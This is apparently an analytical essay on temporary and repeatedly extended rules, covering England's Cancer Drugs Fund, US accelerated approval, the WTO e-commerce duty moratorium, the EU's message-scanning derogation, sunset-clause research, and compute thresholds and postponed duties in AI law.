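Tecartus is unusual, because nearly every drug that reaches a decision gets routine funding. NHS England's latest count, published in January 2025, listed 60 managed access agreements since 2016. Thirty-nine had reached the exit process, and 34 of those drugs (87 per cent) won routine funding. NICE refused two, ended two reviews because the company hadn't supplied complete evidence, and dropped one drug after it lost its licence. Of the 36 drugs that NICE decided on the evidence, 94 per cent won funding. Merron gave a figure of 96 per cent in February 2026 but didn't say which reviews it covered.

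The redesigned fund has also kept to its budget. In 2023–24 it spent £247 million of its £340 million, according to NHS England's *Cancer Drugs Fund activity update Q4 2023-24*. By the end of 2024, more than 64,000 patients had received drugs under managed access agreements. Cancer Research UK's *The new Cancer Drugs Fund has quietly reached a significant milestone* (2018) argues that without this route, companies would have had to wait for their evidence to mature or risk rejection. By 2018, the first two drugs, for Hodgkin lymphoma and lung cancer, had moved into routine funding.

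The reviews usually take longer than two years, and sometimes far longer. *Bridging the Uncertainty* (Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa) counted 24 re-appraisals between February 2022 and March 2025, with a median time from entry to routine funding of 43.6 months. The process often took longer than planned, partly because the re-appraisal itself took time. NICE recommended 23 of the 24 drugs, but five of them for a narrower group of patients than before, so the 23 recommendations include five partial withdrawals. *Trends and Drivers for in Cancer Drugs Fund Use* (Adkins, Greaves and Harris) found that all 13 lung cancer drugs that completed the process were recommended, after an average of 35.8 months and in one case 77.

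It is less clear how much NICE learned in the meantime. In *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, Okediji, Austin and colleagues picked 12 of the fund's topics at random and listed the 30 uncertainties NICE had named when the topics entered the fund. By the second appraisal, 11 were resolved, 5 partly resolved and 14 unresolved. The analysis is preliminary and the sample small, but the researchers work at NICE and have no obvious reason to make the scheme look worse than it is.

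NICE has also made little use of some of the data it did get. *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports that NHS data on survival and length of treatment rarely reached the economic model at re-appraisal, even when including them was feasible. Analysts added the data to 11 past appraisals. NHS patients had typically survived for less time than patients in the trials. In five cases the cost per QALY rose by at least 20 per cent, and in one of them it roughly tripled. In four others it barely changed, because patients had also spent less time on the drug and so cost less to treat. The analysts judged that the new figures would probably have influenced five of the 11 decisions. They had largely chosen cases in which NHS and trial results differed, so the proportion across all drugs is likely to be lower. They also had no NHS data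 on comparable patients without the drug, so they used the trial's estimate of its relative benefit.

Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa found that companies claimed similar QALY gains at entry and at exit, and took this to mean that the early predictions were generally accurate. They may be right, but if the NHS data were seldom used in the model, the second estimate was less likely to differ from the first.

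In the basement example, a review saved money only when it led the residents to return the pump. A drug review can also change the price or the group of patients, and outsiders can't see the price. So it would be too harsh to conclude that a scheme yields little useful information because it ends in the same decision 19 times out of 20. One would also expect a high pass rate if NICE admits only drugs that are likely to succeed. Still, when a drug gets routine funding while its main uncertainties remain open, it is hard to attribute that decision to the evidence collected.

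### Accelerated approval in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own interim arrangement, called accelerated approval, which covers whether a company may sell a drug but not who pays for it. The FDA allows the drug onto the market based on an early measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients do benefit. Tecartus came to market this way, based on its response rate.

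Confirmatory trials have often run late, but the drug stays on sale until the company gives up the approval or the FDA withdraws it. A company already selling its drug has less to gain from finishing the trial and a lot to lose if the result is bad. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial that could assign them to the older treatment when their doctor can prescribe the new one. England's fund gives the company a stronger reason to produce evidence, since routine funding depends on it, and the NHS pays a reduced price in the meantime.

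*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, published in December 2025, estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, received cancer drugs during the accelerated period, up to the end of 2020. About 80 per cent took them for uses that later gained full approval, 3 per cent for uses still awaiting a decision, and 17 per cent, or 30,374 people, for uses later removed from the approved list. In 2020 alone, the share for removed uses was 25.8 per cent. These are shares of patients, so they aren't comparable with England's counts of drugs, but they show that American approvals end fairly often, after many people have had the treatment.

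Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, because starting one afterwards is difficult. Companies must report progress about every six months, and the FDA has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company neglects it. By default, the drug still stays on sale until somebody acts to withdraw it.

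### Whether withdrawal is harder than refusal

Critics of interim access argue that a health service can refuse a new drug fairly quietly, but that taking one away after five years brings appeals, newspaper campaigns and questions in Parliament. If they are right, interim funding often becomes permanent, and the NHS should be more cautious about granting it.

The first fund largely bears this out. Officials had the power to cut costs by removing drugs, but did not use it for more than four years, by which time the fund was far over budget. After the first round of removals, the fund was still heading for an overspend. Even so, NHS England did remove drugs, and soon proposed to remove more. The obvious overspending gave it a reason to act, which the poor evidence on the drugs had not.

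The raw refusal rates for the redesigned fund also support the critics, but the comparison is unfair. Between 2007 and 2014 NICE turned down 55 of the 102 cancer drug uses it appraised, or 54 per cent. At exit from the fund it has refused two of 36, or 6 per cent. Weak candidates never enter the fund, companies can lower their prices before the second decision, and the two figures come from different years. A fairer test would compare NICE's decisions at first appraisal and at exit for drugs with a similar estimated cost per QALY and similarly uncertain evidence. If NICE were more lenient at exit, a likely explanation would be reluctance to withdraw drugs.

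The Tecartus appeal is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies and charities also appeal against first refusals. *NICE To Reassess English Funding Rejections Of Leqembi And Kisunla* (Brizmohun, 2026) reports that in March 2026 NICE had to reassess its rejections of these two Alzheimer's drugs after successful appeals. Neither rejection took a drug away from patients who were receiving it through the NHS.

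Letting existing patients stay on a drug makes withdrawal less cruel and probably easier to carry out. It also encourages a rush to start treatment before the deadline, as happened with the first fund in 2015. The protection matters little for a one-off infusion such as Tecartus, because patients who have had it can't lose it. Withdrawal would instead hurt patients who already know their lymphoma may return next year.

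Refusing a drug at exit also limits later evidence, a problem raised in a question in Parallel Parliament's *Blood Cancer* (2026). Once the NHS stops giving Tecartus to new patients, it stops collecting new data on them. NHS records may eventually show that NICE was wrong to keep a drug, but NICE has to rely on trials and other countries to find out that it was wrong to drop one.

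## Two temporary rules that were repeatedly extended

NICE eventually reaches a decision on each drug, even if late. Two other temporary rules were extended repeatedly because nobody could agree on what should replace them. One is a promise that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) first made in 1998, not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as film downloads. The other is a 2021 EU regulation that let messaging companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Both lapsed within a week of each other in spring 2026, so what the extensions achieved can be compared with what happened when they stopped.

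### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

A country can charge customs duty on films imported on disc, but when people download the same films, customs officers have nothing to inspect. In May 1998, when few companies sold anything by download, WTO ministers declared that they would "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions" and ordered a work programme on electronic commerce. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) lists the questions the programme covered, including how to classify digital products and how electronic commerce would affect developing countries' finances.

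Ministers, who meet roughly every two years, had to renew the moratorium by consensus, so a single member could block renewal. It was a political promise, and no member could bring a WTO dispute over a breach. It lapsed in 1999 and again in 2003, both times because a ministerial conference broke down over other subjects. Members restored it in 2001 and 2004, and none imposed duties during the lapses.

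The 1998 declaration didn't define an electronic transmission, and members came to read the term differently. The revenue lost to the moratorium depends heavily on which reading is used. Suppose a country's residents spend $1,000 million a year on things that arrive electronically from abroad: $10 million on carrying the signal, $200 million on films, music, games, software and books, and $790 million on other digital services. The country would like to charge a 10 per cent duty. Assume for now that the duty wouldn't change how much people buy.

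| Reading | What the moratorium covers | Duty forgone in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | The signal that carries a film, but not the film | $1 million |
| Intermediate | Products that once came in physical form | $20 million |
| Broad | The signal and everything it carries, including services | $100 million |

Some developing countries, including Indonesia, took the narrow reading. In 2018 Indonesia created a tariff heading for software and other digital goods, though it set the duty at zero. The intermediate reading appeared mainly in writing on trade policy. A mixed group of countries, including Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Japan and the United Kingdom, took the broad reading, arguing that nearly all of a download's value lies in its content. The EU has long held that electronic transmissions can include services, which aren't subject to customs duties.

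### The dispute over revenue

Governments that wanted the moratorium to end, such as India's, said it cost them revenue and limited their policy choices. Business Standard's *WTO talks conclude, no consensus on extension of ecommerce duty moratorium* puts the potential loss at about $10 billion a year for developing countries and over $500 million for India. It doesn't identify the source of the estimates or the products they cover, so the figures are hard to check. Some of these governments also wanted duties to shelter young domestic firms from large foreign competitors.

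According to other economic models, which Jose summarises, the revenue would probably be small and the harm to consumers and businesses larger. In the example above, if a 10 per cent duty cut purchases from $1,000 million to $850 million, it would raise $85 million instead of $100 million. The government would have to pay to collect the duty, and local firms that rely on foreign software would have higher costs and might pay less tax. Supporters of the moratorium recommend taxing consumption or profits instead. Many developing countries answer that their tax systems are too weak for that. International talks on taxing digital companies have also stalled, and the United States has threatened trade measures against countries that tax these companies unilaterally.

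The extensions brought some new evidence. Economists published rival studies from 2019 onwards, and in 2022 members agreed to hold more discussions on the moratorium's scope, definition and impact. But much of the disagreement about revenue comes from disagreement about scope, which members can settle only by deciding what the moratorium covers. Factual questions, such as how far a duty would reduce purchases, were hard to study because no country charged one. Listokin raises the same problem about untried policies.

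Renewal became harder as digital trade grew. In 2022, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block it. Ministers then gave the moratorium an explicit expiry date for the first time. It would end on 31 March 2024 unless they or the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences, extended it. In 2024 they set it to expire at the next ministerial conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and did not mention extending it again. According to eTrade for all, they also told the General Council to review the work programme periodically and prepare recommendations for that conference.

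Several parties gained from the repeated renewals. Deccan Chronicle's *WTO MC14 Ends Without Deal as E-Commerce Moratorium Lapses* names Google, Amazon and Meta as the main beneficiaries, although anyone who bought foreign digital services also avoided the duty. Ministers usually negotiated the e-commerce moratorium together with a second one, which stopped members from bringing intellectual property disputes over measures that broke no rule but reduced the benefits another country expected. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that India and several other developing countries wanted to keep the second moratorium and the United States wanted to end it. Each renewal therefore gave something to both supporters and opponents of the e-commerce moratorium, and gave every member a chance to ask for more.

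### What happened in Yaoundé and afterwards

The conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026. The United States and its co-sponsors first asked for a permanent moratorium that included the broad definition. Brazil and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries each proposed an extension until the next conference, with no definition. During the talks, the United States reduced its request to an extension of nearly five years, to the end of 2030, with a review after four. India and South Africa dropped their demand that the moratorium end. Brazil and Türkiye insisted on a two-year extension.

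Brazil argued that artificial intelligence and 3D printing were changing trade too quickly for a long commitment, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (2026) cites diplomatic sources who said Brazil blocked the text in protest at the lack of progress in separate talks on agriculture. Both may be true. Shortly before midnight on 29 March, the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told delegates the draft was "still missing some important numbers", according to the text of her statement in *MC14 Reactions* (2026). The conference closed without agreement and both moratoria expired.

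No duty came into force as a result. Countries could charge one again, but Jose doesn't expect them to start immediately. Their customs officials would first have to decide what counts as a digital import, when it arrives, where it comes from and what it is worth.

Countries that wanted duty-free trade made promises to each other. Sixty-seven members agreed to bring a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce into effect among themselves, which permanently bans duties between them. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports a long argument in July about whether that agreement may use WTO staff and institutions, since it lacks the consensus it needs to become part of WTO rules. The United States didn't join the agreement, but leads another group whose members have promised not to charge each other duties from 8 May 2026. By September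 this group had 25 co-sponsors, including the EU, and its statement counts the content of a transmission as part of the transmission, according to Kanth (2026, in *WTO*), who is critical of the initiative. The United States has also obtained permanent promises in bilateral deals, partly by threatening higher tariffs on other trade.

Among the full membership, Türkiye dropped its objection to a four-year extension in May, but Brazil did not, according to The Nation Thailand. The General Council met again on 5 and 6 October and ended without a decision (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (Trade β Blog, 2026) reports that at that meeting the United States criticised Okonjo-Iweala for agreeing to hold the ratification documents of the 67-member agreement, and the EU defended her.

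### Scanning private messages in the EU

EU privacy law generally forbids companies from inspecting private messages. The 2021 regulation made a temporary exception, or derogation, that let them use automated tools to look for child sexual abuse material and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Scanning was voluntary. The exception was due to end on 3 August 2024, by which time lawmakers hoped to have a permanent law.

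In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would make detection and reporting compulsory. Many child protection groups supported it, while critics nicknamed it "Chat Control" and called it a threat to everyone's privacy (CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*). The European Parliament has been ready to negotiate since November 2023, but Parliament and the member governments have not yet agreed on a text. In 2024 they extended the exception to 3 April 2026.

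The open question is partly factual. Lawmakers need to know how many victims scanning helps to find and how often it flags innocent people. In an open letter to Parliament, more than 800 scientists and researchers said that current tools produce too many errors to work reliably across hundreds of millions of users. At that scale, the case for scanning depends heavily on the false alarm rate. Suppose people send a billion messages a day, of which one in a million contains abuse material. A tool that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand would flag 900 abusive messages and about a million innocent ones. With a false alarm rate of one in a million, it would flag about 1,000 innocent ones.

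To collect this evidence, the regulation required companies to report each year on their scanning and the Commission to report by August 2023 on how the regulation was working. The Commission published its report that December and concluded that the data were insufficient to say whether the regulation struck a proportionate balance between protecting children and protecting privacy, because companies and national authorities had supplied incomplete figures that were hard to compare. A few months later, lawmakers extended the exception without the evidence that should have informed their decision, and the scanning continued.

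In March 2026 Parliament voted for another extension, to August 2027, on stricter terms (Help Net Security, *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027*, 2026). Companies would look only for known material or material that users or trusted organisations had flagged, would scan only people whom a judicial authority had found reasonable grounds to suspect, and would not scan end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Parliament and the governments couldn't agree on these terms in time, and the exception lapsed on 3 April.

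Scanning then became unlawful, though another EU law still required companies to remove illegal material from their services. Google, Meta, Snap and Microsoft announced they would keep scanning voluntarily. Antena 3's *UE a lăsat să expire legea care permitea scanarea pentru abuzuri sexuale*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, describes an earlier gap in 2021, before the regulation took effect. Over 18 weeks, reports of abuse material from EU accounts to the American clearing house fell by 58 per cent. Child protection groups expected a similar drop in 2026, but the comparison holds only if companies stop scanning, which four of the largest said they wouldn't do. A spokesperson for Parliament declined to say whether it had assessed the lapse's likely effects.

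By July Parliament had dropped its demand for judicial authorisation and asked only that encrypted messages be excluded (Telecompaper, *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*). The Council accepted Parliament's amendments to close the gap quickly (Bicer, 2026, *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection*) and gave final approval on 23 July. The new exception runs until 3 April 2028 and doesn't cover messaging apps where end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied" (The Brussels Times, *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*). Negotiations on the permanent law continue.

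Companies did fairly well out of the delay, since they could scan without being required to. Opponents of compulsory scanning also benefited, because it never became law. The delay was worse for people who think the interim rule goes too far, and for child protection groups that want compulsory detection. Nathalie Meurens, an advocate for those groups, said after the July vote that "temporary measures cannot become the norm".

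### The case for extending again

Repeatedly extending a temporary rule is often a failure, but the WTO moratorium shows that it can also be sensible. For 28 years, members who disagreed about what they had promised all behaved the same way, because charging no duties was consistent with every interpretation. Defining the promise would have forced some members to accept an interpretation they had rejected, and they might have refused to renew the moratorium. Without the extensions, they would probably have had no common rule, which has been the case since March 2026.

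Short extensions also let a government that doubts the revenue estimates wait for better ones without giving up the right to charge duties. Brazil's point about 3D printing is reasonable. If a factory prints a machine part from a file, the file replaces an import on which the country might have collected duty, and nobody knows how common that will become. Renewal by consensus also gives smaller countries some bargaining power, which they would lose by agreeing to a permanent moratorium.

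In the EU, the interim rule let existing scanning continue while lawmakers debated a far more intrusive proposal. Someone who opposes compulsory scanning but accepts voluntary scanning might prefer repeated extensions to either permanent alternative.

### The reply that it spares them the decision

The main objection to an extension is that it postpones a decision that someone will eventually have to make, often on worse terms. In 1998 a permanent moratorium would have cost governments very little, because so little trade was digital. By 2022 several of them thought it was expensive. Governments had learned more by waiting, but they also had more to disagree about.

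An arrangement that suits the negotiators may serve other people badly. Trade ministers could accept an undefined moratorium, but a small software exporter had to guess what rules would apply in two years. Over 230 business organisations have asked governments for more certainty, according to the international business lobby ICC (2026). In the EU case, the people most affected are children and the users of messaging apps, and neither group can veto an extension.

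Frequent renewals also expose a rule to unrelated disputes. Three of the 12 ministerial conferences from 1999 to 2026 ended without renewing the moratorium, at least two of them for reasons unrelated to digital trade. If a quarter of conferences keep failing, a rule has about a 24 per cent chance of lasting a decade without a break if it needs renewal every two years (0.75⁵), and about a 56 per cent chance if it needs renewal every five years (0.75²). This calculation slightly overstates the advantage of long extensions, because members fight harder over them, as they did in Yaoundé.

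But the objection assumes that the parties would decide if they couldn't extend, and the events of 2026 only partly support that assumption. The WTO lapse did lead to a decision on the definition, but only among countries that mostly agreed on it already. The full membership is still arguing over the length of the next extension. After the EU lapse, both sides made real concessions within four months, but they agreed to another extension, much as Congress tends to respond to a funding deadline with another continuing resolution.

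The moratorium is easier to defend than the scanning rule. The question it leaves open is mostly political, and governments can start charging duties later, although a domestic industry that failed for lack of protection may not come back. The scanning rule affects people's privacy and children's safety every day, and better data could answer part of the question it leaves open. Lawmakers could have made each extension conditional on companies reporting, in a common format, how many messages they scanned, how many they flagged and how many flags were wrong. Even without a permanent law, lawmakers would then have known more at each renewal than at the one before.

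## What studies of many temporary and reviewed rules have found

The moratorium and the scanning rule are well documented because they caused trouble. Temporary laws that legislators quietly renew or drop attract less attention, so individual cases are a poor guide to how often such laws work. Scholars who have studied temporary rules in general disagree about whether an end date improves a law. They have better evidence on how temporary laws pass than on what legislators learn from them.

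The main argument in favour is Gersen's. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, disputes most of its premises and recommends a presumption against temporary laws.

### The effort of passing a law twice

In response to the objection that legislators must pass a temporary law again to keep it, Gersen argues that a permanent law also takes effort to keep, because its supporters must defend it against repeal. He expects a temporary law to be easier to pass at first and harder to keep in the year it expires. In between, it should take less effort to defend than a permanent law. If a law expires in its third year, for example, opponents who can block its renewal then have little reason to seek repeal in the second.

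Suppose that passing a permanent law takes 10 units of political effort. A temporary version takes 7 now and 7 more when legislators make it permanent after *k* years, and they count a cost as a tenth smaller for each year they can put it off. The temporary version then costs

$$7 + 7 \times 0.9^{k}.$$

This comes to 12.1 for a three-year term and 9.4 for a ten-year term, so the three-year law takes more effort than the permanent one and the ten-year law takes less. But if defending the permanent law takes 1 unit of effort a year, its total over the first three years rises to 12.4, slightly more than the three-year law takes. Gersen concludes that neither temporary nor permanent laws take more effort in general.

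Kysar points out that the second vote is wasted effort if the original policy was right. To use end dates well, legislators would have to know in advance which of their laws rest on poor information, and she doubts they often do.

### Whether legislators use what they learn

Gersen's central premise is that legislators who decide in stages know at least as much at the second stage as at the first. If information alone determined their decisions, they would choose the best policy more often. He limits this claim to questions that have a correct answer given the facts.

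Gersen's examples of how legislators respond to new information are mixed. Congress repeatedly extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and eventually made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But it let a tax break for legal services provided by employers expire in 1992. Gersen concludes from examples like these that Congress neither renews everything automatically nor reliably acts on evidence. He acknowledges that he had no comprehensive study to draw on.

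Kysar notes that Congress can also correct a law that has no end date. In her example, Congress wrote a ban on entry by foreigners with HIV into statute in 1993 and removed it 15 years later, in 2008, to reflect a new scientific consensus that their travel posed little health risk. A five-year limit might have ended the ban sooner, or Congress might have renewed it twice without much thought. Kysar suspects that when a renewal does get close attention, lobbying is often the reason.

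Gersen also assumes that an end date protects the public from laws passed in a panic. Kysar replies that people also underreact to danger. They dismiss evidence that contradicts their beliefs, tolerate risks they have lived with for years, and give too much weight to immediate costs. She cites the decades it took to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If the public is underreacting, an automatic expiry could remove a protection that was already too weak. Gersen accepts that demand for a law may be too low before a danger becomes obvious. His argument therefore supports an end date mainly when the first response was excessive, which is hard to judge at the time.

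Gersen also expects temporary laws to make lobbyists more honest, because a lobbyist who will need the same legislators again in three years has a reason not to mislead them now. Venture capitalists similarly pay start-ups in instalments and keep the right to stop, though Gersen concedes that milestones are harder to specify for a law. On lobbying, Kysar answers that frequent contact can also make legislators dependent on the lobbyists. A trade association will turn up at every renewal, unlike most of the people who pay for its tax break. Both effects are plausible, but neither scholar measures them.

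They do agree that temporary laws have one weakness as experiments, because people respond differently to a rule they expect to end. Investors may rush to use a temporary tax cut, which makes it look more effective than a permanent one would be. A company may delay complying with a costly environmental rule in the hope that it will lapse, which makes the rule look less effective. Congress might then keep the tax cut and drop the environmental rule because of misleading results. For this reason, Gersen thinks temporary laws produce better information when legislators are waiting for outside research, such as a medical study, than when they are testing how people react to the law itself.

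A temporary rule can also change behaviour after it ends. Kysar describes a one-off tax break for American companies that brought foreign profits home. The congressional staff who estimated its cost added about $1 billion because they expected companies to keep later profits abroad, hoping for another tax break.

### Control over later decisions

An end date in a law lets today's legislators decide what their successors must discuss. According to a study that Gersen cites, expiring laws significantly limited the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs in 1992. Temporary laws also give Congress more power over government agencies, which need its approval again to keep their programmes. But the current majority risks having a later one rewrite its law. Gersen expects that risk to deter legislators from passing temporary laws when majorities are unstable.

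Kysar is less confident that an end date can make Congress do anything it doesn't want to do. Congress writes its own procedural rules, almost nobody outside can enforce them, and members get around them when political pressure is strong enough. Her main example is the budget, where official estimates count a tax cut's cost over a fixed number of years, so a cut that expires halfway through looks much cheaper than a permanent one. Congressional staff listed 18 tax provisions due to expire in 1990 and 69 due to expire in 2010.

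The large tax cuts of 2017 also had end dates that lowered their official cost. That cost was projected at $1.5 trillion over ten years, while an outside budget group estimated $2.2 trillion without the end dates (Underhill and Ayres, 2022, *Sunsets Are for Suckers*). Legislators who set an end date to lower the official cost may have no open question in mind, so counting laws with end dates is a poor way to find out how often legislatures try to learn.

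Kysar's presumption against temporary laws is strongest for laws made temporary for budget reasons, and weaker for emergency and experimental laws. Gersen's presumption in favour of temporary laws applies mainly to newly recognised risks and other areas of great uncertainty. The two therefore disagree least about rules that legislators adopt while waiting for evidence.

### Why the fallback matters at renewal

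Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models whether a temporary law is renewed when it expires. In the model, renewal depends on whether a few key politicians find the permanent policy that would otherwise apply acceptable, not on the temporary policy itself. In the United States, these politicians include the president, the median member of the House majority, and the 60th senator, whose vote can overcome a filibuster.

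Suppose, for example, that a temporary law has cut a tax rate to 15 per cent, the permanent rate is 25, and two politicians must agree on any new rate. One wants 14 per cent and the other wants 18. Both think 25 is too high, so they can agree on a lower rate, though it may not be exactly 15. If the permanent rate is 17 instead, one politician wants a lower rate and the other a higher one, so each blocks the other and the rate returns to 17 when the temporary law expires. If an election replaces the second politician with one who wants 15, both want a rate below 17 and can renew the law in some form.

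Oh proposes estimating the chance of renewal by combining the votes on the original law with information about how the key politicians have changed since. If a member wasn't there for the original vote, researchers can use the votes of similar colleagues to predict how that member would vote. Deals across different subjects make the prediction harder.

The model fits several earlier cases fairly well. Most key members of Congress prefer another continuing resolution to a shutdown, and neither the European Parliament nor the member governments wanted a ban on scanning, so in both cases politicians went back to the temporary rule. At the WTO, the fallback was only a right to charge duties, which nobody was using, so Brazil lost little by blocking an extension. None of these cases tests the model, since it is easy to fit an explanation to a known result.

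### Whether an end date wins support

If end dates help opponents compromise, bills that have them should pass more often. In a study summarised by Underhill and Ayres, Fagan and Bilgel examined a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 2007 to 2009 Congress. About 31 per cent of the bills had some kind of time limit. Of those, 13 per cent became law, compared with 5 per cent of the permanent bills.

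The two groups of bills may differ in other ways. For example, some temporary bills renew programmes that most members already want to keep. Using a statistical model, Fagan and Bilgel estimate that adding a sunset clause raises a bill's chance of passage by about 60 per cent. If that increase is proportional, it would raise a 5 per cent chance to 8 per cent, well short of 13 per cent. Their data can't show whether sunset clauses win over opponents or work in some other way.

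Underhill and Ayres tested the effect on opinion with a randomised experiment. In autumn 2019 they paid 1,639 American adults three dollars each to take an online survey. Each participant read about one proposed law, which aimed either to reduce drug overdose deaths or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Participants then rated their support for the law from 1 to 7.

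The researchers wrote a liberal, a neutral and a conservative version of each law. The liberal drug law allowed supervised injection sites, the neutral one trained people who respond to overdoses, and the conservative one increased penalties for possession. The liberal Medicaid law expanded benefits and eligibility, the neutral one gave patients more information, and the conservative one required many patients to work or volunteer.

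Each version of the law had no end date, a standard sunset clause or a conditional sunset clause. Under the standard clause, the law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Under the conditional clause, it would expire after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. The two subjects, three political leanings and three end-date options made 18 different descriptions, each read by about 90 people.

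| Average support (1 to 7) | Liberal law | Neutral law | Conservative law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No end date | 4.75 | 5.64 | 3.54 |
| Standard sunset clause | 4.49 | 5.56 | 3.87 |
| Conditional sunset clause | 4.68 | 5.50 | 3.92 |

Across all the laws, neither kind of sunset clause had a significant effect on support, although the researchers had predicted one. Support rose only for the conservative laws, by about a third of a point. Much of that increase came from liberal participants, who were more willing to accept a conservative law if it had an end date, while conservative participants showed no similar shift toward liberal laws. The paper's title refers to this imbalance.

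The imbalance needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. In the table, the increases for conservative laws are only about 1.5 to 1.7 times their standard error, while researchers usually look for about 2. The difference in the effect of an end date between conservative and neutral laws became statistically significant only after Underhill and Ayres adjusted for participants' politics and other characteristics. They ran many comparisons without correcting for how many they ran, and the study was too small to give reliable results for liberals or conservatives separately. Both laws also had goals that liberals cared about more, so an experiment on border security might come out differently.

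The compromise explanation also does not easily explain why people who already agreed with a conservative law liked it more when it had a conditional sunset clause, although the clause put the law at risk. Perhaps they took the clause as a sign of confidence. Participants in general thought a law was more likely to work if it had a standard sunset clause, even though the clause contained no information about the policy. They also thought either kind of clause made Congress less likely to keep an ineffective law. Conservatives were more sceptical of this than liberals, which might explain why sunset clauses changed their views less.

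Conditional sunset clauses were no more persuasive than standard ones. They can be written in two ways. A clause can end the law unless an evaluation finds it effective, but still require Congress to vote on renewal after a good result. Or it can keep the law in force automatically after a good result. If Congress doesn't act, a successful law lapses under the first version and continues under the second. In both versions, much depends on who does the evaluation and what counts as effective.

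### Scheduled reviews in American states

The participants in the experiment never saw a review take place, but American states have held many. The first state sunset law passed in 1976, and by 1982, 36 states had one, most of them aimed at closing agencies that were no longer useful. A survey Kearney published in 1990 found that 12 states had since stopped their reviews. The reasons included the time and money the reviews took, lobbying by the affected interests, low public participation, and fewer closures than expected.

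The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, judged that the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. A more favourable study of Tennessee found that the state's sunset law had led to more review of agencies. The two findings are compatible, because legislators can examine an agency closely and still decide to keep it. An agency that expects a review may also improve beforehand, so the number of closures doesn't measure everything a review achieves. Still, twelve states that had used the reviews decided they weren't worth the cost.

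Interest groups can also lobby over which programmes a review covers. A 1977 bill in Congress would have put all federal programmes on a five-year sunset. According to Kysar, interest groups got tax breaks excluded from the bill. The programmes with the strongest defenders may therefore be the least likely to face review.

### Planned adaptation and air quality standards

Planned adaptation, which means arranging research before a rule is reviewed, appears to be rare. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) surveyed US environmental, health and safety regulation and found only five programmes that practised it.

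Their leading example is the review of national air quality standards. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each standard every five years. Agency staff first assess new research on how a pollutant affects health, then set out options for the standard. An independent scientific committee comments on this work. The EPA then publishes a proposal, takes public comments and makes a final decision, which may be to keep the existing standard. If the EPA misses the deadline, the old standard stays in force.

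The EPA has often missed the deadline for reviewing its air quality standards. In 1997 it set its first standard for fine particles, which lodge deep in the lungs, after the American Lung Association sued over a late review and won a court deadline. The annual limit was 15 micrograms per cubic metre. The EPA kept that limit in 2006 and lowered it to 12 in December 2012, again under a court deadline. The next review ended in December 2020, eight years later, and left the limit at 12. A new administration reopened the decision and lowered the limit to 9 in February 2024. In November 2025, after another change of administration, the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the new limit.

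The EPA's reviews have taken longer than the five years Congress intended, but they kept going because outsiders could take the agency to court when it was late. Each decision also had to address the research that had built up since the last review. But the EPA chose a limit of 12 in 2020 and 9 little more than three years later, and the change of administration mattered at least as much as the new evidence.

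### Applying the findings to companies

None of these studies looked at voluntary promises by companies, and some of their findings probably don't carry over. A default probably protects a company's promise less than it protects a law, because a legislature finds it hard to overturn a default, while a company can usually change its own policy with the agreement of a few executives or a board. An AI developer can withdraw a safety promise the day after it continues by default, and can renew an expired one just as easily.

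Oh's model supports the same conclusion. Changing a law requires agreement among several politicians, who often want different things. In a company, by contrast, the people who decide whether to renew a promise may all prefer the outcome without renewal, which is usually no promise. The chance of renewal then depends on whether customers, employees, investors or governments would penalize the company for dropping the promise.

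Kysar's point about rules that a body enforces on itself applies even more strongly to companies. Congress has an opposition party that can object in public when the majority evades a rule. A company that postpones its own review may not have to tell anyone, and outsiders who notice usually can't sue, though they can sue the EPA when it misses a deadline. They might have a legal claim if the company put the promise in a contract or made misleading statements about it.

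Participants in the experiment thought some laws were more likely to work merely because they had an end date. If people react to company promises in the same way, a developer could gain trust by announcing a review date before arranging a review. Nobody has tested this on the regulators, customers and employees whose trust a developer would most want, and they may know enough to ask who will carry out the review.

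## Placeholder thresholds and postponed duties in AI law

A law about the most dangerous AI models has to define which models it covers, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, so policymakers have used training compute as a placeholder. A US executive order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its most strictly regulated class. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the executive order.

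The AI Act also has duties that apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, regardless of compute. The EU postponed these duties because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them were due to start.

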